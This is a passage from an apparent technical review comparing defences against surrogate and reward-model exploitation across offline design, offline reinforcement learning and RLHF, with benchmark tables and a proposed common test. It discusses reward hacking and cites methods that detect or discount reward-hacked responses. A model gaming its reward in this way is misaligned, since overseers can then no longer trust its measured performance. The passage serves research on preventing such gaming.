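Adversarial training adjusts the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, within narrow limits, to raise this probability, and adjusts the surrogate's weights to lower it. The probability has no useful gradient with respect to those weights, so training lowers an upper bound on it instead.

BOSS and IGNITE control much the same quantity. For small noise with mean zero, the change in the average prediction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s\,\|\nabla h\|$. With $a = 0.1$ and $s = 0.01$, the probability that this change exceeds $a$ in absolute value is 32% when the gradient norm is 10 and 5% when it is 5. Like IGNITE, BOSS therefore misses changes in individual predictions that cancel in the average.

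BOSS improved 56 of 66 comparisons, by 2.08 points on average. The average falls to 1.6 points without a single result on TF-Bind-10, where one optimizer's score rose from 0.664 to 0.964 while no other score on the task exceeded 0.70. COMs and plain gradient ascent did better without BOSS early in the search, but the regularized versions overtook them as the number of steps grew. This fits a defence against exploitation, which should matter more the further the optimizer goes.

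### RoMA in later comparisons

RoMA was one of the 11 optimizers in both studies, and its scores without the added penalty were poor. In the IGNITE table it scores 0.569 on Ant, against 0.897 for COMs, and 0.665 on TF-Bind-8, against 0.980 for plain gradient ascent. The BOSS table covers more tasks and gives a similar picture. These are the scores without BOSS:

| | Best in data | Gradient ascent | COMs | RoMA |
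|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.299 | 0.896 | 0.574 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.937 | 0.821 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.506 | 0.483 | 0.490 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 0.439 | 0.980 | 0.946 | 0.665 |
| TF-Bind-10 | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.628 | 0.547 |
| ChEMBL (molecules) | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

RoMA beats plain gradient ascent only on Ant. Ant is also the only task where gradient ascent scores far below the best design in the data, as we would expect if it were exploiting the surrogate. Smoothing nearly doubles the score on Ant, while COMs triples it. On four of the other tasks, plain gradient ascent also beats COMs, so there is little exploitation to prevent on those tasks.

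The early and late results for Ant are not directly comparable, because the early version had 12,300 designs and the later one had 25,009. Plain gradient ascent's results changed at least as much as RoMA's, from nearly four times the best measured return to about half the best normalized score. Poor tuning or a faulty reimplementation could also have lowered RoMA's scores. On TF-Bind-8, RoMA scored exactly 0.665 in every run, which suggests that the search kept returning the same sequence. The same four researchers produced both tables, so the tables do not independently confirm each other.

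A separate group tested RoMA with one proposal as well as with 128. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, compared 16 methods on eight tasks, and the choice of score mattered a great deal:

| | D'Kitty, one design | D'Kitty, best of 128 | Average rank, one design | Average rank, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
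| Gradient ascent | 0.57 | 0.87 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| COMs | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| RoMA | 0.30 | 1.02 | 9.4 | 7.8 |

RoMA found the best D'Kitty body of any method when allowed 128 attempts, but when allowed only one, its choice was the worst of any method and fell far below the 0.88 of the best body in the data. Its smoothed surrogate evidently led the search to some excellent designs but did not rank them highest. Taking the best of 128 uses the true objective to pick the design, which hides most of the damage from exploitation. By the stricter one-attempt measure, RoMA ranked no better than plain gradient ascent.

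Conservatism can also fail. One of the eight tasks is the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs. The best design in the data scores −13, while a single design from RoMA scored −33 and one from COMs scored −3,099. No point in the function's usual domain scores below about −310, so the search with COMs had left that domain.

### Critics that measure distance from the data

Yao and colleagues apply the slope limit to a second network and leave the surrogate unsmoothed. This source critic $c$, borrowed from the Wasserstein GAN, learns to give high scores to measured designs and low scores to the optimizer's proposals. The search then maximizes the surrogate subject to

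$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[c(x')\big]-c(x)\le 0$$

so that a proposal must look at least as typical as the average measured design. The slope limit is what ties the critic to distance. If $c$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$, the left side can't exceed $K$ times the average distance from $x$ to the data. A large gap therefore proves that a proposal is far away, but a small gap does not prove that it is near, because the critic may have failed to notice the difference. The critic keeps training on new proposals as the search proceeds. Its slope limit comes from clipping the weights, the technique that Gulrajani and colleagues found to favour very simple functions.

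The search subtracts $\lambda$ times the gap from the surrogate's prediction and updates $\lambda$ as it proceeds. No fixed value worked best on all eight tasks. With the critic, gradient ascent improved its average rank from 9.0 to 7.4 for a single design and from 11.0 to 7.6 for the best of 128. Bayesian optimization, which uses uncertainty estimates to choose where to search next, improved from 8.8 to 3.8 and from 6.6 to 3.0 on the same two measures, the best ranks in the study. The benefit varied widely by task. For a single design from gradient ascent, the critic raised the score from 0.57 to 0.89 on D'Kitty but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.01 on a task of choosing drug doses.

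In one task, the critic kept the search away from molecules where the surrogate's errors were largest. The goal was to design oily molecules with few rings, and only 2.7% of the molecules in the data have two or more. The surrogate's typical error was 25.5 on those molecules, compared with 4.6 overall. Ordinary Bayesian optimization proposed a molecule with two rings, which scored poorly. Adding the critic led it to propose a long chain without rings that scored 22.1, while the best molecule in the data scored 11.3.

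*Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) uses a critic of this kind, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, together with a KL penalty that pulls the proposals towards the distribution of good designs in the data. The method is meant to produce varied proposals, since an optimizer that only maximizes a score tends to crowd them around one peak. Variety also helps guard against exploitation, because a single false peak is less likely to spoil the whole set.

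Another approach changes the distance. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) represents each design by a vector $z_i$ and adds a loss over pairs of designs:

$$\sum_{i\le j}\max\Big(0,\ \frac{|v_i-v_j|}{\|z_i-z_j\|}-L\Big)$$

The limit $L$ is the median of these ratios. If two designs differ by 1 in value but lie only 0.1 apart, their ratio is 10, and with $L = 2$ the pair adds 8 to the loss. Moving them 0.5 apart lowers the ratio to 2 and removes that loss. This makes the true objective less steep with respect to the new distance, which no penalty on the surrogate can do. However, it tightens the error bound only if the distances change unevenly. Stretching all of them tenfold would also reduce the loss, but every new design would then be ten times further from the data, so the bound would not change.

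A smoothed surrogate still predicts a single value for each design, without estimating how uncertain that value is. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) criticises gradient ascent on deterministic surrogates in general for this reason. It favours models that predict a distribution of values, so that the search can discount designs whose value is uncertain.

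### How reliable is the simulated truth?

Three of RoMA's six original tasks used a learned model as the true objective, because testing a new protein, molecule or superconductor takes a laboratory. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be inaccurate. For superconductors the evaluator is a random forest, whose rankings correlated at 0.92 with held-out real measurements. A random forest averages the measured values of similar materials, so it scores even a physically impossible material within the range of its training data. The test can therefore understate the harm done by designs far from the data.

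IGNITE leaves superconductors, Hopper and the ChEMBL molecules out of its main table, citing earlier work that found their evaluators inaccurate or noisy. RoMA's six tasks included superconductors and Hopper, and its molecule task also used the ChEMBL database. The tests that removed parts of RoMA used only Hopper. Trabucco and colleagues list Hopper's simulator as exact, so the objection to that task is more likely noise than inaccuracy, and the scores did vary widely between runs.

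No laboratory appears to have made and measured a design found with RoMA, IGNITE, BOSS or a source critic. Yu and colleagues say that their evaluation involved no real experiments. TF-Bind-8 is the closest substitute, because the binding strength of every possible eight-letter sequence is known and the evaluator can look it up. When Yao and colleagues allowed one proposal on this task, plain gradient ascent and RoMA both scored 0.43, slightly below the best sequence in the data at 0.44. COMs matched that best score exactly in every run, so it had probably returned a sequence from the data. Gradient ascent with the source critic averaged 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

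## How the defences compare across the three settings

A limit on slope means something definite for the torques in a robot's joints and very little for a sentence. The settings also differ in how the optimizer works, how long it runs and how researchers judge the result:

| | Input space | Usable distance | What fixes the output scale | Optimizer | Optimization budget | New labels | Measure of success |
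|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Text | None agreed: edits, embeddings or paraphrase | Comparisons, weakly | Reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ | Training steps, KL distance or $n$ | Possible, often from another model | Win rate or gold reward |
| Offline reinforcement learning | States and actions, as numbers | Straight-line, after rescaling | Recorded rewards | A policy that follows the Q-function | 1 to 3 million training steps in the main studies | None | Return of the final policy |
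| Offline design | Numbers or sequences | Straight-line for numbers, learned for sequences | Measured values | Gradient ascent on the design | 50 to 300 search steps, usually for 128 designs | None during the search | Best of 128 designs |

### Why the headline gains are not comparable

In offline design, RoMA scored 1.71, compared with 1.24 for plain gradient ascent. In offline reinforcement learning, RORL scored 86, compared with 51 for SAC-10. On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularization won 59% of comparisons, compared with 53% for a KL penalty. These gains can't be ranked against each other because they have no common unit. In RoMA's table, a score of 1 matches the best design already measured. In offline reinforcement learning, a score of 100 matches an expert's return. A win rate is how often an answer beats a reference answer, regardless of the margin, so a policy that is slightly better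 on every prompt would have a win rate of 100%.

The scale varies even within design. Trabucco and colleagues describe the same scale as RoMA's, but in the tables of *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, the best measured sequence for TF-Bind-8 scores only 0.439, so a score of 0.9 there greatly improves on the data rather than falling short of it.

Selection matters more than units. Fu and Levine justify scoring the best of a batch on the grounds that a laboratory can make many designs in parallel and keep the best. That is reasonable for a laboratory that can afford 128 tests, but it demands little of each design. If each proposal independently has a 4% chance of beating the data, the chance that at least one of 128 does so is

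$$1-(1-0.04)^{128} \approx 99.5\%$$

On the molecule task, only about the top 4% of RoMA's proposals beat the best measured molecule. On Hopper, RoMA's best controller returned 2,467, but its median controller returned 560, less than half the 1,362 returned by the best controller in the data. On the D'Kitty robot, Fu and Levine's method, NEMO, had the highest best-of-128 score in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, 431.6. Its median score of 180.8 was the lowest of the six medians in that comparison and below the score of the best body in the data.

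Scoring a method by the best design in a batch also favours methods whose designs vary more. The largest of 128 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. A method whose designs average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 will have a best design of about 1.06, while one that averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3 will reach about 1.28. A defence that makes every search a little safer can therefore score lower than one whose proposals vary widely.

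BOSS raised the best score in a batch of 128 in 56 of 66 comparisons, but it helped much less consistently at the 75th percentile, where Dao and colleagues report 24 gains, 20 losses and 22 results with no change. The gains there averaged 2.1 points and the losses 0.6, so BOSS still helped on balance.

Evaluations in offline reinforcement learning don't allow researchers to select only the best results. Gao, Xu and colleagues averaged 500 episodes from the last ten evaluations of five training runs, so every bad episode lowered the score. RLHF studies vary in whether they show the damage from continued training. A curve of gold reward shows it, but Ackermann and colleagues used the checkpoint with the best win rate, so a collapse after that peak would not lower the score.

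### How hard each test pushed

A defence against exploitation should matter most under strong optimization, so a test at a single modest budget is weak evidence of how well it works. In best-of-$n$ sampling, optimization pressure increases with $n$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested ordinary reward models up to $n = 60{,}000$, a KL distance of about 10. Wu and colleagues tested their paraphrase-trained reward model at $n = 64$, a distance of about 3.2. It selected better responses there, but ordinary reward models do the most damage at larger distances.

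Policy flatness has had harder tests in RLHF. Deng and colleagues trained for two passes through the data and found that gradient regularization no longer helped by then. Because Ackermann and colleagues compared reference resets with fixed KL weights over a range of KL distances, theirs is the best-controlled result for flatness. Nobody appears to have run either kind of test on a language reward model with a capped slope.

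In offline reinforcement learning, the optimization pressure depends on $\alpha$, TD3+BC's weight on the Q-function. Gao, Xu and colleagues raised it to 4 on robotic-hand tasks where they otherwise used values between 0.02 and 0.5. With the gradient penalty, the policy depended less on a strong cloning term. This is good evidence that a flatter Q-function can withstand stronger optimization, at least while some cloning remains. The experiments do not show the effect of training length, because their runs all lasted one million steps and RORL's lasted three million. RORL's attack tests do not measure resistance to optimization pressure, because they disturbed a policy that had already been trained.

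Yu and colleagues extended RoMA's search from 300 steps to 500 and found stable scores on all six tasks. However, RoMA also shortens its steps as the predicted gain grows, so the last 200 steps may have moved the designs very little. With the limit on predicted gain set at four standard deviations, a search that has reached 3.6 takes steps a tenth of their original size. BOSS provides somewhat better evidence on how smoothness holds up in longer searches, since its advantage for gradient ascent and COMs appeared only later in the search.

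### Smoothness against its rivals

**KL penalties and other constraints.** Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularization is the only smoothness method here that has fully replaced a KL penalty. It did better than the penalty on AlpacaFarm and GSM8K but worse on summarization. They note that some recent work has already dropped the penalty for rewards that a program can check. But their method makes the policy flat, so its success does not show that a smooth reward model could work without a KL penalty.

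For Q-functions, smoothness has worked as an addition. Gao, Xu and colleagues applied their gradient penalty and relaxed constraint to BEAR, which keeps the policy's actions within the range of the recorded ones, as well as to TD3+BC. These are averages over their datasets, most of which mix expert data with worse data:

| | 18 datasets for running robots | 16 datasets for a robotic hand |
|---|---|---|
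| BEAR | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| BEAR with both changes | 94.3 | 116.9 |
| TD3+BC | 87.7 | 74.3 |
| TD3+BC with both changes | 106.6 | 116.3 |

The gains hold under different constraints, but each algorithm kept a constraint. Kostrikov and colleagues found that adding a gradient penalty to SAC, which has no constraint, did not help.

**Ensembles.** Fu and Levine tested an obvious alternative to smoothing, which is to train several surrogates on resampled data and climb their average prediction. RoMA used the same tasks and the same number of proposals:

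| | Best in data | Ensemble, best | RoMA, best | Ensemble, median | RoMA, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 3.152 | 2.924 | 3.357 | 2.910 | 3.230 |
| Molecule | 6.558 | 6.525 | 6.890 | 6.412 | 6.160 |
| Superconductor | 73.9 | 88.0 | 103.9 | 48.7 | 69.0 |
| Hopper | 1,362 | 1,877 | 2,467 | 363 | 560 |

RoMA wins seven of the eight comparisons, although its limit on the predicted gain may explain some of this. An average of several networks is also a weak baseline, because it applies no penalty where the networks disagree.

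Even subtracting the networks' disagreement fails when they make similar errors. Fu and Levine fitted 32 networks to a few points on a sine curve, using different starting weights and resampled data. Far from the data, the networks mostly gave similar, wrong predictions.

Yang and colleagues found that RORL, which combines smoothing with an ensemble, still needed the ensemble. Versions with six, eight and ten Q-functions began with similar scores, but the score of the version with ten fell considerably less as the attacks grew stronger. PBRL, which penalizes disagreement among ten Q-functions without smoothing them, averaged 74.4 on the standard datasets, compared with RORL's 85.7. RORL also applies its penalty at perturbed states, so the difference cannot be attributed to smoothing alone.

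*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when the Q-functions in an ensemble disagree or when annotators disagree about what the reward should be. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds, with simulated annotators. None of the nine algorithms it was compared with limits the Q-function's slope, so we can't tell whether smoothing would have done as well. Singha also assumes that the bound on a reward's error rises with uncertainty. This assumption would fail if every model and annotator made the same mistake.

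In the worked example, this approach, like a slope cap, guards against narrow spikes but can still fail far from the data. Networks fitted to the same three points are unlikely to have a narrow spike in the same place, so their disagreement would reveal it. But suppose they all extend the last line, with slopes that average 0.25 and have a standard deviation of 0.1. At $x = 10$ their scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 2.2, which is still above the best measured design's score of 1. The optimizer therefore goes to $x = 10$, where the true value is −15. The standard deviation grows with distance here, so subtracting a large enough multiple of it would keep the optimizer near the measured designs, which no slope cap alone can do.

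Gao, Xu and colleagues compared their method with an uncertainty discount. UWAC, an actor-critic algorithm that discounts uncertain Q-values, averaged 34.7 on the running robots and 112.3 on the robotic hand, while their modified TD3+BC scored 106.6 and 116.3. Most of the gap on the running robots reflects differences between the underlying algorithms, since plain TD3+BC, with neither defence, scored 87.7 there.

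**Conservative training.** Whether RoMA or COMs ranks higher depends on the test. RoMA led in its own paper, but COMs did better on Ant in later work and ranked higher when each method could propose only one design. COMs also had a gap between its best and typical results. Its normalized average was 0.985 for the best of 128 designs and 0.590 for the median, although that median was the highest of any method in the COMs paper. Adding IGNITE to COMs hardly changed its score.

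RORL gives the clearest comparison because its components can be removed separately. Under attack on Walker2d, removing the conservative term reduced performance about ten times as much as removing Q-smoothing. Smoothness therefore seems to be a supplement to conservatism, as expected, since a smoothness limit still lets a score keep rising away from the data.

### A common test

A fair comparison would run four versions of each optimizer: one with no defence, one with smoothness, one with a rival defence and one with both. Suppose either defence alone adds 4 points of true value. They are substitutes if the two together still add 4, and they solve different problems if together they add 8. All four versions should have the same data, network size, number of training or search steps, and number of trial settings, with the settings chosen without the true objective.

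The true objective has to be trustworthy far from the data, where the optimizer will end up. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) uses test functions with known formulas, so it can evaluate every point of a search as well as the final design. These functions are much simpler than proteins, so a complete design test would also need real measurements, as in TF-Bind-8. In offline reinforcement learning, researchers can replay the policy's actions in a simulator and compare the Q-function's prediction with the resulting return. In RLHF, people should check a sample of the gold model's scores, especially late in training.

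A second comparison should match distance instead of budget: KL distance for text, distance from recorded actions for a robot, and distance to the nearest measured design. Miao and colleagues offer another measure for text. Let $h$ be a compressed vector that their reward model computes for a response, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of those vectors for responses written before reinforcement learning. Then

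$$D^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

measures how unusual the response is, allowing for the normal spread in each direction. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, and Miao and colleagues flag a response when a value that large would occur less than 1% of the time. Across four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked responses stood out as outliers. For a common test, one fixed network should supply the vectors, since a defence that changes the reward model would otherwise change the ruler too. An unusual response can also be a good one, so this distance cannot replace the true objective.

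The test should then sort the errors into narrow peaks and broad wrong trends. For each input whose learned score exceeds its true value by more than a set amount, researchers can search for a small change that lowers the learned score but leaves the true value about the same. The error counts as a narrow peak if such a change removes more than half of the overestimate, and as a broad wrong trend otherwise. In the earlier example, deleting the odd five-word ending removes all six points of its false gain, while deleting five words from the 900-word answer removes 0.05 of its six points. The number of errors of each type depends on what qualifies as a small change, so researchers should fix that in advance and repeat the count with a larger radius.

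A slope limit that works should mainly reduce the number of narrow peaks. If both counts stay the same but the policy moves less, the defence has only slowed the optimizer. To tell these outcomes apart, a study needs results along the whole path, including well past the point where the undefended optimizer's true value peaks. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* argues for evaluating whole paths in design because the quality of the final candidates does not show how the search evolved. A design study should also report results for all 128 proposals and, separately, for the one the surrogate ranks first.

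Best-of-$n$ sampling would be the easiest setting to start with, because equal $n$ already means equal KL distance and a single large set of scored responses can be used to compute the results for every smaller $n$.
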